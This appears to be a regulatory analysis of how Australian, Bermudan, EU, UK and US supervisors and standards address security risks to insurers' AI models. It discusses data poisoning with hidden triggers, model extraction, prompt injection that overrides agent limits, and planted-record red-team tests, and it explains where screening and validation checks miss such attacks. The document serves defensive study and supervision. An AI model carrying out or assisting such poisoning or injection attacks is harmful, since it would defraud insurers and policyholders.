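The best-known security failure at an Australian insurer happened in 2022, when Medibank, a large private health insurer, lost the personal data of about 9.7 million current and former customers. It began with a contractor's stolen password. The following account comes from the Australian Information Commissioner's *Concise Statement* (2024), which sets out the privacy regulator's allegations in court. Medibank told investors that it intended to defend the case.

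An IT worker employed by a contractor saved his Medibank passwords in his web browser at work. The browser copied them to his personal computer, where malware stole them around 7 August 2022. One of the passwords was for an administrator account with access to most of Medibank's systems. On about 23 August, the attacker used the passwords to log in to Medibank's network remotely. Medibank didn't require multi-factor authentication, so a username and password were enough.

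Security software sent alerts about the intruder on 24 and 25 August, but neither Medibank nor its service provider escalated them properly. The attacker then copied about 520 gigabytes of data, including diagnoses and treatment dates. Medibank didn't realise that customer data had been taken until 16 October at the earliest, 54 days after the first remote login. A 72-hour reporting deadline helps little during such a period because it starts only when the insurer becomes aware of the incident. The attacker later published some of the data on the dark web.

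On paper, Medibank looked better prepared. The Commissioner lists 31 security-related policies, standards and procedures, though some are successive versions of the same document. One covers "zero trust", an approach in which systems keep checking users after they log in. According to the same filing, the core security team had 13 full-time staff, and the annual cybersecurity budget was A$1 million at a company with revenue of about A$7.1 billion.

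The Medibank breach did not involve an attack on a machine-learning model. But the same administrator account might well have let an intruder alter a model's files or training data, so multi-factor authentication would have protected those too. The main difference is that Medibank's software detected the intruder within about two days, whereas a poisoned claim submitted by a real customer would probably have set off no alert.

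#### Extra capital and court cases

APRA increased Medibank's capital requirement by A$250 million from 1 July 2023, to remain in place until the insurer completed a remediation programme to APRA's satisfaction, according to FX News Group's *APRA takes action against Medibank Private following review of major cyber incident*. APRA also ordered a targeted technology review, according to iTnews' *Medibank faces fresh tech review in ongoing hack fallout*.

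An insurer required to hold extra capital keeps the money, unlike one that pays a fine, but it can't pay that money out to shareholders or spend it on growth. If Medibank could have earned five percentage points more by using the A$250 million elsewhere, the requirement cost it A$12.5 million a year. The cost continues until the insurer fixes the weaknesses, which gives it a reason to fix them quickly that a single fine wouldn't provide.

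Medibank's *Financial results for year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports cybercrime costs of A$34.9 million, down from A$39.7 million the year before. The company described its security programme as "largely embedded" and expected to spend less than A$20 million the following year, mainly on investigations and litigation. That forecast excludes any penalties or damages. It is unclear whether APRA has lifted the extra capital requirement.

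The privacy case was still open at that point. The Commissioner argues that Medibank committed a separate contravention for each of the 9.7 million people affected or, alternatively, a single contravention affecting them all. The maximum penalty is A$2.22 million per contravention, so the total could be at most about A$21.5 trillion, which no court would impose, or A$2.22 million. The maximum is therefore almost no guide to the likely outcome. Customers are also suing in a class action, and the Full Federal Court refused Medibank leave to appeal in that case, according to a notice listed with Medibank's *2026 AGM Chair and CEO address* (2026). The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Consolidated Writ* (2023) sets out another group action.

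An insurer that buys its AI from an outside provider is unlikely to escape liability by blaming that provider. In October 2025, the Federal Court ruled on penalties in a privacy case against Australian Clinical Labs. MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* concludes from the case that companies can't avoid liability merely by relying on outside providers.

#### A penalty for missing tests

In a more recent case that relied on the same security standard, CPS 234, Bendigo Bank admitted that it had no systematic programme for testing the controls that verified customers' identities at its Alliance Bank business. APRA said the standard required one. According to The Adviser, a penetration test in 2020 had found some of the weaknesses, but the bank had not fixed them before an attack in March 2023. The Federal Court ordered the bank to pay A$8 million.

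Bendigo Bank's penalty was for breaching a law on the accountability of banks and their executives, not CPS 234 itself. Wood (2026) reported in *Regulator warns insurers after $8 million Bendigo Bank cyber penalty* that insurers now have the same accountability duties. APRA could make a similar argument against an insurer that left its fraud model out of its testing programme, but it would first have to show that the model needed testing.

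### APRA's review of AI

In late 2025, APRA examined how a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees were using AI. It has not disclosed which firms it examined or how many. All were adopting AI, and many were trialling or introducing it in areas such as claims triage and fraud detection. On 30 April, APRA (2026) reported its findings in a letter to every firm it regulates.

APRA found gaps in what firms' security testing programmes covered. Firms had not adapted their access management systems to AI agents, which act on a network without being employees. Staff used AI tools outside approved controls, and firms often relied on policies or later checks when they could have blocked the tools. The letter lists prompt injection, data leakage, insecure connections between systems, and the manipulation or misuse of agents as common routes of attack. It doesn't mention data poisoning,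 model theft or inputs altered to cause errors in a fraud or pricing model.

The threats APRA chose mostly concern language models and agents, probably because firms were adopting these fastest. APRA gives less attention in its security findings to the older predictive models that score claims and set prices, even though fraudsters have a more direct reason to attack them.

APRA's other findings apply to both kinds of model. Firms tended to check AI at a single point in time or by sampling, and few monitored models continuously for drift, bias or failed controls. Many risk and internal audit teams lacked the skills to examine AI. Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses, and few had shown that they could replace a critical AI provider. Firms often had difficulty seeing where a supplier's training data came from, which makes the risk of poisoning hard to judge.

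Boards were keen on the benefits of AI, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to question management about the risks. APRA thought they relied too much on vendor presentations and summaries. A vendor's presentation is likely to report the model's accuracy, which is little help in spotting a hidden trigger in it.

APRA now expects firms to have an inventory of their AI tools and uses, human involvement in high-risk decisions, and credible fallback processes where AI supports critical operations. It also expects security assessments before a model's release and throughout its life, penetration testing, and controls that address AI-specific threats. Those controls could cover poisoning if an insurer or its supervisor identifies it as a threat.

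In *APRA's AI letter*, Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) described these as the first AI-specific expectations APRA had published. APRA presents them as applications of its existing, technology-neutral rules. When it wrote the letter, APRA was still finishing its plan for reviews of individual firms, studies across the industry and discussions with AI suppliers. It said it would also consider whether it needed new policy, and threatened enforcement against firms that managed AI risks badly. In its November *System Risk Outlook*, APRA again warned that AI-related risks were escalating rapidly.

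### Bermuda's cyber code and draft AI guidance

Bermuda is a centre of reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for their own risks. Reinsurers rely heavily on data from client insurers about insured property and past losses. If that data feeds a pricing or catastrophe model, a client or someone who has broken into its systems could distort the model's results by falsifying the data, without accessing the reinsurer's network.

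The Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA), which supervises the island's insurers, has had a cyber risk code of conduct for them since 2021. The code also covers the managers and intermediaries that serve insurers. It calls for a board-approved cyber risk policy, regular risk assessments and prompt notification of serious incidents. The BMA can consider a breach of the code when it judges whether an insurer conducts its business soundly and prudently.

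On 14 August 2026, the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA) proposed guidance on how this code and its other rules apply to AI. Its paper, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services in Bermuda* (2026), covers all the financial firms the BMA regulates.

#### The provisions on model security

The draft guidance asks firms to consider AI risks within their existing cyber risk management. The risks it lists include "evasion, data or model poisoning, prompt injection, jailbreaking, model or data extraction". Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The guidance also lists AI agents that misuse their tools or privileges, and compromised suppliers.

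The glossary defines some of these terms more broadly than usual. Data poisoning includes corrupting information that a model retrieves while working, as well as its training data. Evasion includes shaping behaviour, as well as inputs, to avoid detection by an AI system. That would cover a fraud ring that spaces out its claims because it has learned what the fraud model flags.

For high-impact actions by AI agents, the guidance advises that "controls should not rely solely on prompts or model instructions." An insurer that lets an agent pay claims should therefore enforce a payment limit in ordinary software, where hidden text in an invoice can't override it. Other suggestions include isolating agents, logging their actions and being able to restore an earlier version of a system.

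The BMA's wording on testing is weaker. For material or higher-risk uses, attack scenarios "may be considered within existing vulnerability testing, red-teaming, tabletop exercises" or similar. The BMA doesn't set a frequency or a method. It says "should consider" describes how it interprets existing duties and doesn't create a separate one. Firms may use different controls if these achieve the outcomes the law requires.

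Under the BMA's approach, how much a firm does depends on each use of AI, and a use's importance is assessed separately from the harm it could do. An agent doing a minor administrative task could still be high-risk if it has broad access to sensitive data. This is better than treating internal tools as safe because they make no important decisions. But the BMA's assessment factors, like EIOPA's, don't explicitly include whether outsiders write the material a model processes.

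#### Responses and current status

The BMA had already consulted on a discussion paper in July 2025. Most respondents thought existing rules largely covered the risks of AI, and many warned that detailed requirements would soon be out of date, according to the BMA's *Stakeholder Letter* (2026). They also wanted the BMA to avoid copying rules designed for retail customers, since much of Bermuda's business is between institutions. None of the themes in the BMA's summary concerned attacks on models.

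Some respondents wanted the rules to recognise the commercial benefits of AI more explicitly. The BMA replied that governance should depend on risk and impact. It accepted most of the other points, and its August proposal includes no approval process for AI, no universal duty to report AI incidents and no requirement for a person to review every output. The BMA also accepts that suppliers may refuse to disclose training data or source code, in which case a firm can test the system more or restrict it to less risky uses.

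In *BMA consults on AI guidance for Bermuda financial services sector* (2026), Walkers welcomed the BMA's decision to base controls on each use of AI and not only on the firm's size. The consultation closed on 30 October. By early December, the BMA did not appear to have published the responses or final guidance.

### What each approach gains and loses

The attacks that each supervisor names in its AI document differ considerably.

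| Attack | APRA's letter | Bermuda's draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Not named | Named |
| Manipulated inputs | Not named | Named as evasion |
| Prompt injection | Named | Named |
| Model theft | Not named | Named as model extraction |
| Membership inference | Not named, but data leakage is | Not named, but data extraction is |

The main advantage of Australia's approach is that its standard already applies to every model an insurer uses. Insurers can't avoid it by launching a system before a deadline, as they can with the EU's high-risk duties, and it doesn't exempt older pricing methods. APRA can also enforce the standard by requiring insurers to hold extra capital, and a court has penalized a bank partly because it lacked the tests the standard requires.

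Those powers are easier to use against ordinary security failures than against attacks on models. Few people dispute that remote access to a health insurer's network needs more than a password, so it was fairly easy to identify what Medibank should have done. There is no similar agreement on what protection against a hidden trigger in a model is "commensurate" with the threat. An insurer could argue that documented attacks on insurers' models are scarce and the known defences unreliable, so it was reasonable to spend the money elsewhere. That argument has some merit, but it is weaker for cheap measures such as keeping an earlier version of the model.

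A general standard also makes it easy for firms to reuse their old checks. APRA criticised firms for treating AI as "just another technology", but nothing in CPS 234 suggests they should treat it differently. The April letter partly corrects this, though an insurer that tests only for the attacks listed there could still leave its fraud model untested against poisoning.

Bermuda's draft would make that omission harder to excuse, since a reinsurer could no longer claim that its supervisor had never mentioned poisoning or model theft. The BMA can also ask to see test results and incident records, so a list of suggestions may influence what firms prepare. It can update guidance more quickly than a binding rule when new attacks appear. However, a reinsurer can consider every attack on the list, decide that none justifies a test, and still follow the guidance if its reasoning is plausible.

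APRA could have both advantages without rewriting its standard by adding a list like Bermuda's to the non-binding practice guide it already publishes for CPS 234. Insurers would then know which attacks to consider, and the existing duty to test would remain binding.

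## NIST and financial-sector control lists for AI systems

Bermuda's draft guidance names many attacks on models but leaves insurers to decide what to do about them. Three technical documents give assessors more to check: a cybersecurity profile for AI from the US standards institute NIST, an AI risk framework for financial firms that the US Treasury released in 2026, and a European standard from the standards body ETSI. All three are voluntary, but some insurance supervisors already refer insurers to NIST for ordinary cybersecurity.

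### Replacing Hong Kong's control list

Hong Kong's Insurance Authority lists NIST's Cybersecurity Framework among the standards that insurers can use when they design their defences. Section 3.3 of the Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework (CRAF) goes further and lets an insurer replace the CRAF's control principles with another framework. The section mentions insurers whose headquarters already assess the whole group against NIST's framework. An insurer has to meet six conditions:

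- The other framework covers the systems, processes and people that support its Hong Kong business.
- The insurer maps that framework's scope to the CRAF's control principles.
- It carries out extra assessments to close any gaps, or to enlarge the sample of Hong Kong evidence if it is too small.
- The assessor is independent, is not on the insurer's staff and holds one of the CRAF's listed qualifications.
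- The insurer submits the results in the authority's format.
- The assessment ended no more than a year before submission.

An insurer that uses another framework must show that it covers what the CRAF covers, but the insurer gets no credit for additional controls on AI. It could therefore satisfy section 3.3 with NIST's general framework and ignore the AI profile. The main benefit is that an insurer that already organises its assessment around NIST's framework can add the AI profile without starting a separate exercise. Small insurers may find this route expensive, since a low-risk insurer can use its own staff for a CRAF assessment but not for an alternative one.

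### NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI

Version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework groups 106 desired outcomes, called subcategories, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) goes through all 106 and notes where AI calls for something different.

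NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers the use of AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI. The draft gives each subcategory a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each area, with suggestions and references to other documents. It doesn't define "AI", but it includes regression among the techniques it covers, so a simple motor tariff would be in scope even though it might fall outside EIOPA's Opinion. One of the examples under Secure is insurers that use AI to set premiums.

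Several entries under Secure would help protect a fraud model.

| Subcategory | What the draft adds for AI | Draft priority |
|---|---|---|
| Data inventory (ID.AM-07) | Record where training data came from and how developers transformed it | 1 |
| Managing changes (ID.RA-07) | Log changes to the model, its data and its settings, since their effects are hard to predict without testing | 2 |
| Backups (PR.DS-11) | Keep tested backups of validated models and clean training data | 2 |
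| Supply-chain programme (GV.SC-01) | Treat data as part of the supply chain | 2 |
| Checks before signing (GV.SC-06) | Consider how open a supplier is about its data, training and evaluation | 2 |

The data inventory entry includes the warning that "modified data could indicate data poisoning has occurred." An insurer could check for modified data by recording a digital fingerprint of each training file and verifying it before retraining. This would detect an intruder's edits to old claims, but not a false claim submitted through the normal form, because nobody modifies that record after it arrives.

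The backup entry fills a gap in the CRAF's recovery principles. NIST's draft recommends backups of "validated model versions, clean training datasets, and configuration files", specifically for recovery from poisoning or a compromised model. An insurer often won't know which of its data sets are clean until it discovers the attack, so it would need to keep several dated versions.

On suppliers, Megas and colleagues write that "data provenance should be weighted just as heavily as software and hardware origin." They count both the training data and the data a finished model receives. By that definition, a repair shop that sends invoices to an insurer is part of the supply chain for the insurer's model. The NAIC's questionnaire, by contrast, lets an insurer list past claims as internal data.

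The draft is less helpful on protecting stored data. It lists poisoning as a concern but concludes that the remedies are the same as for other software, namely encryption and backups. Neither helps against a planted claim, because the insurer will encrypt it and back it up along with the genuine ones.

In one of the draft's examples, a model that looks for intruders on a network keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker repeatedly triggers its alarm without doing any damage, and the model gradually learns to treat that behaviour as harmless. Megas and colleagues suggest either not letting such a model learn continuously or validating the data before it learns from them. A fraud ring could do much the same to an insurer's fraud-detection model by submitting small genuine claims, and the insurer could use the same two remedies.

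#### Revisions and current status

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Many commenters found the priority levels unclear. NIST said in its *Discussion Essay* (2026), published before a working session in April, that it would prefer to remove them. It argued that priorities differ between sectors, go out of date quickly and may conflict with those in other profiles. A low priority could also make it harder for a security team to fund a control that its organisation badly needs.

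These are good reasons for a document that restaurants and power companies will also use. Small insurers would still lose useful guidance, because a "1" beside the data inventory gives a security manager who knows little about machine learning a place to start. A supervisor or trade association could restore that guidance with a shorter list for insurers, and NIST accepts that priorities can work well in profiles for a single sector.

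As of November 2026, the web page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the project's status as "reviewing comments" and showed no draft newer than December 2025. NIST had planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026. It has also renamed the project, replacing "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". An insurer that uses the December 2025 draft should expect its wording, and possibly its structure, to change.

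NIST is developing detailed controls for securing AI systems. A separate part covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, and would suit a fraud model. NIST is also developing a new edition of its attack taxonomy that focuses on AI agents, and has opened it for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

### The financial-services framework

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework covers more than security. The US Treasury says it adapts NIST's general guide to using AI responsibly, the AI Risk Management Framework, to financial firms' operations, regulation and consumer-protection duties. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, coordinated the work with the financial sector's security council and more than 100 financial institutions, according to Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

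The Cyber Risk Institute's FS AI RMF contains 230 control objectives, in areas such as data, model validation, monitoring and third-party risk. Each describes a result that a firm should achieve, and the firm chooses how to achieve it. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* lists the EU's AI Act and Singapore's AI guidelines among the framework's sources. Other sources come from banking, including US supervisory guidance on model risk, so an insurer may have to restate some objectives in insurance terms.

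A firm first completes a questionnaire that places it at a stage of AI adoption. It then uses a matrix that links each control objective to a risk and a principle of trustworthy AI. The matrix sorts the controls by stage, as Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains, so a firm that is only trying out AI has a shorter list than one that depends on it.

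Scaling controls by AI adoption makes more sense than the CRAF's one-year limit on counting a technology as new, because a firm's stage should rise as it relies more on AI. But a single stage for a whole company can be too low for one important model. Suppose an insurer's only AI is a fraud model that approves 80% of its motor claims without human review. If the questionnaire places the insurer at an early stage because it has only one use of AI, the insurer could miss controls that the model needs. It would be safer to choose that model's controls as if the insurer were at a later stage.

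#### Support and adoption

The framework is final, unlike NIST's profile, and firms can use it now. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* describes it as one of six planned publications from the Treasury's partnership with industry. The industry's involvement shows support for the framework, but not that firms have adopted it. No public list of adopters appears to exist, and no insurer seems to have published results from using it.

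The framework may also need updating fairly soon. Megas and colleagues noted in December 2025 that NIST was revising the AI Risk Management Framework, on which the financial version is based.

### Where ETSI goes further

ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a British government code of practice. ETSI published it as a technical specification in 2025 and later adopted it as a European Standard. It is separate from prEN 18282, the draft standard that supports the EU's AI Act, so following it doesn't create a presumption that an insurer complies with the Act.

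The standard has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. It assigns duties to the system's developers, its operators and the organisations that control its data. An insurer that builds its own fraud model has all three roles. Many provisions use "shall", so an organisation that claims to follow the standard must meet them, whereas NIST's profile offers suggestions.

Two provisions are particularly useful against attacks that supervisors tend to overlook. Developers that offer outsiders an interface to a model must have controls against attacks through it, such as query rate limits. Such controls directly address model theft, although a patient attacker who needs only 41 quotes would stay under most limits. Developers must also document where they obtained public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. With a source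 and date for each item, they can check whether a reported attack affected their data.

ETSI also expects security testing before deployment, preferably by independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system, whereas assessors under the CRAF don't need AI-specific skills.

### A control against poisoning under each list

Suppose a motor insurer retrains its fraud model every quarter on 100,000 settled claims, and an assessor wants to know how well the model is protected against poisoning. The controls below follow the subjects each list covers. The tests and thresholds are examples, and an insurer or its supervisor could choose others.

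| List | Control | Evidence to request | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's profile | Keep a history of the training data and a recoverable earlier model | The source, date and label history of each record, and the log of the last recovery exercise | Pass if the insurer can trace 50 random records to the original claim and to whoever set the label, and can restore last year's model so that it gives the same scores as before on a fixed set of claims |
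| Financial-services framework | A named owner validates each retrained model before release | Four quarterly validation reports, signed and dated before release | Pass if the share of fraud caught on independently verified claims never fell by more than five points |
| ETSI's standard | Skilled, independent testers attack the system before release | The testers' report and proof of their relevant experience | Pass if testers plant 250 records with a hidden trigger in a copy of the training data and the insurer's checks stop the resulting model before release |

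The test based on NIST's profile takes little work. If 5% of the training records have no traceable source, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are untraceable, the chance falls to about 40%, and the assessor would need to sample 299 records to raise it to 95%. However, a fraud ring's planted claims would usually pass, because each one has a real claimant and a complete file. Passing the test shows that the insurer could find and remove those claims once it suspected the ring, but not that the data is free of planted claims.

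The validation test can detect an attack only if the test set includes claims that the attack affects. In the earlier example of a poisoned fraud model, the share of fraud caught fell by 12.5 points, enough to fail the test. But the share might not fall at all on claims from before the fraud ring started, so an insurer that reuses the same test set every year could keep passing.

Finding enough recent fraud is also difficult. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a random audit of 1,000 claims finds about 20 cases, and missing one of them changes the result by five percentage points. The insurer could add confirmed fraud cases, preferably ones discovered without the model, such as through tips from other insurers or police investigations. Many of the cases its investigators have confirmed reached them because the model flagged them, so those cases reveal little about the fraud it misses.

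The planted-record test comes closest to measuring whether the defences work. Testers have to run it on a copy so their records never reach the live model. Many insurers would probably fail, given how badly standard screening performed against planted records in experiments. An insurer that fails learns that it can't rely on screening and should put more effort into human checks and recovery. If it passes, it has shown only that it can stop the trigger the testers chose, and a ring might choose a subtler one.

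An assessor with limited time should probably start with the first test, because an insurer that can't trace its records or restore an older model will struggle to recover from any poisoning attack. The third test is most useful for a model that pays claims without human review.

### Voluntary lists and working defences

No law requires insurers to follow any of the three documents, but ignoring them may become riskier over time. Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use NIST's profile as a benchmark for whether an organisation took enough care. Lowenstein makes a similar point about the financial framework, since state regulators look to such guidance for emerging best practice. Examiners could therefore start asking insurers about voluntary controls fairly quickly.

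More seriously, an insurer can often satisfy a list with documents. Lowenstein reports that many of the financial framework's controls specify how a system should behave, who is responsible and what evidence should withstand an audit. Such controls are better than general principles, and naming an owner makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else checked the data. But a validation report can be complete and signed even if the test used the wrong insurance claims.

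Some commenters on NIST's profile raised a related concern about the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses wherever NIST found nothing specific to AI. They argued that the phrase could hide real differences. For example, language models face prompt attacks and theft of their weights, which ordinary controls don't fully address. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for matters such as provenance checks and recovery tests.

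NIST replied that the people it consulted consistently wanted a profile that builds on existing practice. It pointed out that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. It proposed replacing the phrase with a plainer statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for a security programme. It preferred this to a longer version reminding organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components and their outputs.

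Building on existing practice makes sense for most of the profile, because an insurer doesn't need a second set of rules for passwords or encryption, and security staff are more likely to use a document whose structure they already know. It makes less sense for stored training data, where the usual safeguards don't cover the attack that insurers are most exposed to. The reminder that NIST preferred to omit would also have been useful to an insurer whose security team has never considered the fraud model its responsibility.

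In the US Treasury's announcement of the financial framework, an official said the new resources would help firms adopt AI faster by "reducing uncertainty and supporting consistent, scalable implementation." KPMG describes the framework's aim as "contextualizing, not replacing, standards". A common list of controls saves work, particularly for an insurer that answers to several state regulators, and gives suppliers one set of questions to prepare for.

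But faster adoption helps only if the controls reduce the risk, and there is little evidence yet that they do so for hidden triggers. Supporters could reasonably respond that no list can require a defence that doesn't exist, and that records, backups and named owners limit the damage in the meantime. That is a good reason to use the lists, as long as insurers and supervisors treat a completed list as evidence of preparation and don't assume that the model can resist an attack.

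## Simulated attacks on insurers' live systems

A simulated attack can show whether an insurer's controls work, which a completed control list cannot. Hong Kong, the EU and the UK all run threat-led tests, in which hired specialists secretly attack an insurer's live systems. These tests suit attacks on networks, so insurers would have to adapt them to learn whether someone could poison a claims model.

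### How a test works

The most detailed public rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs threat-led tests under DORA. It follows TIBER-EU, a method that European central banks developed for testing financial firms. A test has six main steps:

1. **Scoping.** The insurer chooses the critical functions to test, such as paying claims. It also agrees on "flags", the specific goals that the testers will try to reach in the systems behind those functions.
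2. **Intelligence.** An outside company spends about four weeks studying who might attack the insurer, how they would do it and which weak points they could find.
3. **Scenarios.** The testers use this research to plan realistic attacks. In one scenario, a criminal group might trick a claims handler into revealing a password and then look for a way into the payment system.
4. **Attack.** For at least 12 weeks, the testers try to break in, move between systems and reach the flags.
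5. **Review.** The testers and the defenders replay the attack together. They may also try out alternatives that the testers didn't have time for.
6. **Remediation.** The insurer plans how to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors see a summary of the test and the plan.

A small control team at the insurer manages the test. The defenders, called the blue team, don't know about it, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert. Everyone involved should use a code name for the test where possible. The authority assigns at least two test managers, and the Commission encourages authorities not to let them also supervise the insurer during the test, partly because the test is meant as a learning exercise.

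Testers have less time than real attackers, so if they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network, to let them test the next stage. If the defenders catch them, the testers may be able, as a last resort, to resume the attack with the defenders' knowledge.

An ordinary penetration test usually covers one system in isolation. A threat-led test also covers people and procedures, including whether the helpdesk resets a password for a stranger and how quickly staff respond to an alarm.

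### Which insurers must take part

Hong Kong selects insurers by their CRAF rating, while the UK's main programme, CBEST, covers firms that matter to the whole financial system.

| | Hong Kong | EU under DORA | UK's CBEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers tested | Medium and high risk | The largest, unless the authority releases them | Systemically important firms |
| Where | Production, or a close replica of a component if the operational impact would be unacceptable | Live production systems | Live corporate systems |
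| Who attacks | Independent experts with recognised qualifications | Outside testers, or the firm's own staff in some tests | Accredited outside companies |
| Authority's role | Receives the gaps found and their risk ratings | Takes part in every phase | Publishes combined findings each year |

In Hong Kong, each simulation must include at least three scenarios that run from the first break-in to the attacker's final goal. The Insurance Authority expects a simulation every three years and after a significant change that materially raises the risk. A new data supplier or a new model that pays claims without human review could be such a change. Only high-risk insurers need a formal process for resolving the weaknesses that a simulation reveals.

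DORA's normal interval is also three years, but its thresholds are much higher. An insurer normally has to take part if it meets two sets of criteria. The first set requires more than €1.5 billion in annual premiums, more than €10 billion in technical provisions (money set aside for future claims) and more than 3.5% of the total assets of its country's insurers. The second requires at least one of the following: more than €3 billion in premiums, more than €30 billion in provisions or more than 10% of national assets.

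These criteria fit life insurers better than motor insurers. Life insurers hold large provisions because they may pay claims decades later, while motor insurers settle most claims fairly quickly. A motor insurer with €4 billion in premiums and €5 billion in provisions would not meet the first set. The 3.5% criterion applies only to insurers that sell life cover, alone or with other types, so it is unclear whether a pure motor insurer could meet the full set. Authorities can also consider a firm's importance and dependence on technology, so such an insurer might still have to take part. But the automatic selection could miss some of the insurers that a poisoned fraud model would harm most.

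EU rules require outside testers to have a manager with at least five years' relevant experience, two more people with at least two years each, and five references from earlier assignments. An insurer may use its own staff for some tests but must hire outside testers for every third one, and the intelligence provider must always be external. If an insurer can't find a company that meets all the criteria, it may hire one that doesn't and take steps to manage the extra risk.

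### What the British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests on banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructure, such as clearing houses. It doesn't give the number of insurers tested or report any findings for insurers alone.

Testers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per test. The Bank doesn't report how many tactics failed, so these figures don't give a failure rate. A single attack also needs many small steps, some of which are almost impossible to prevent. A normal first step, for example, is finding employees' names on a public website.

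Most of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had unpatched systems or weak passwords, and staff at some kept passwords in spreadsheets or open file shares. Helpdesks did not always check who was asking for help. Some attacks went unnoticed in their early stages because monitoring was poorly tuned. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff, or a malicious insider.

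One finding especially relevant to AI is that some firms had not properly separated their software development systems from those that run the business. Developers often build and retrain models on development systems, which may have weaker security. If the two are poorly separated, an intruder could move from a data scientist's computer to the live fraud model or its training data.

Firms also rated their own ability to collect and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores exceeded their targets in every area. That ability is different from resisting an attack, so the scores don't contradict the test results. But they suggest that supervisors shouldn't rely on self-assessment alone, and the same caution applies when an insurer grades the security of its own models.

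### Cost, secrecy and smaller insurers

The EU's staffing rules give a rough idea of the minimum cost. Two intelligence specialists working for four weeks and three testers working for 12 weeks add up to 44 weeks of work, which would cost €440,000 if each week cost €10,000. This assumes full-time work and leaves out preparation, reports, the insurer's own staff and repairs. The total is about 0.015% of a year's premiums for an insurer with €3 billion in premiums, and 2.2% for one with €20 million.

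The European Commission excludes smaller firms mainly because the tests are complex and risky, not because of their cost, and it limits them to firms for which they are justified. A simulated attack on live systems can crash them, or lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. A small insurer with few security staff might struggle to contain an accident, and its failure would do less damage to the financial system than a large insurer's would.

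These are good reasons to spare a small insurer a full test, but they don't make its models safer. The insurer may use the same claims software as a large competitor and have nobody on its staff who understands how the software works. STAR-FS, a similar UK framework introduced in 2024 for a wider range of firms, is a partial solution, and the Bank encourages more firms to use it. DORA also allows several firms to take part in a pooled test. If many insurers depend on one supplier's claims model, they could learn more from a pooled test of that supplier than from separate tests of their own networks.

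Results are normally secret because a test report describes how to break into an insurer's live systems. The EU rules prohibit testers from disclosing results without permission. The Bank publishes only combined findings, and with just 13 tests, separate figures for insurers might identify particular companies. So policyholders, investors and other insurers can't tell how well any one insurer performed, or whether a test involved its models at all.

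### Attackers who use AI

In 2026, supervisors repeatedly warned that AI was making attacks on ordinary systems faster and easier. In May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) advised firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences fast enough to match such attacks. In June, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning. It urged authorities to account for the risk in their supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

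The European Supervisory Authorities followed with their joint statement of 31 July, which considers DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation and lists testing among the DORA requirements that remain highly relevant. It encourages firms to adjust their existing controls for prevention, detection and management. It also calls for continuous monitoring for vulnerabilities and has an annex of example actions, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026). The statement adds no new rules, but GRC Report's *EU Financial Regulators Warn Frontier AI Is Compressing the Time* describes it as clarifying supervisors' expectations.

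On 19 November, the FCA, the Bank and its Prudential Regulation Authority published draft guidance on cyber resilience. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reported that the guidance is relevant to insurers and explains how existing rules apply. Firms can comment until 26 February 2027.

The regulators also published a separate set of AI practices, which are not binding or open for consultation. In these, they warned that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a software flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months. They said firms should therefore look for weaknesses continuously and install fixes automatically where feasible. They also said boards should seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not only that their design is sound. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) also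 reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 88% of respondents expected frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their cyber risk within two years.

This faster pace makes a threat-led test less useful for finding flaws. A 12-week attack every three years covers less than 8% of the time, and a serious flaw discovered the day after the test ends could go untested for almost three years. It is still useful for checking whether staff notice an intruder and respond well, because those abilities change more slowly than the list of known flaws.

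AI can help insurers search for flaws between tests, but the British regulators note that its results may vary from run to run. If a tool finds a particular flaw in 70% of runs, at least one of three independent runs would find it about 97% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real runs tend to miss the same flaws. People also still need to check what the tool reports.

The Bank will also include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is separately preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several cyber incidents at once.

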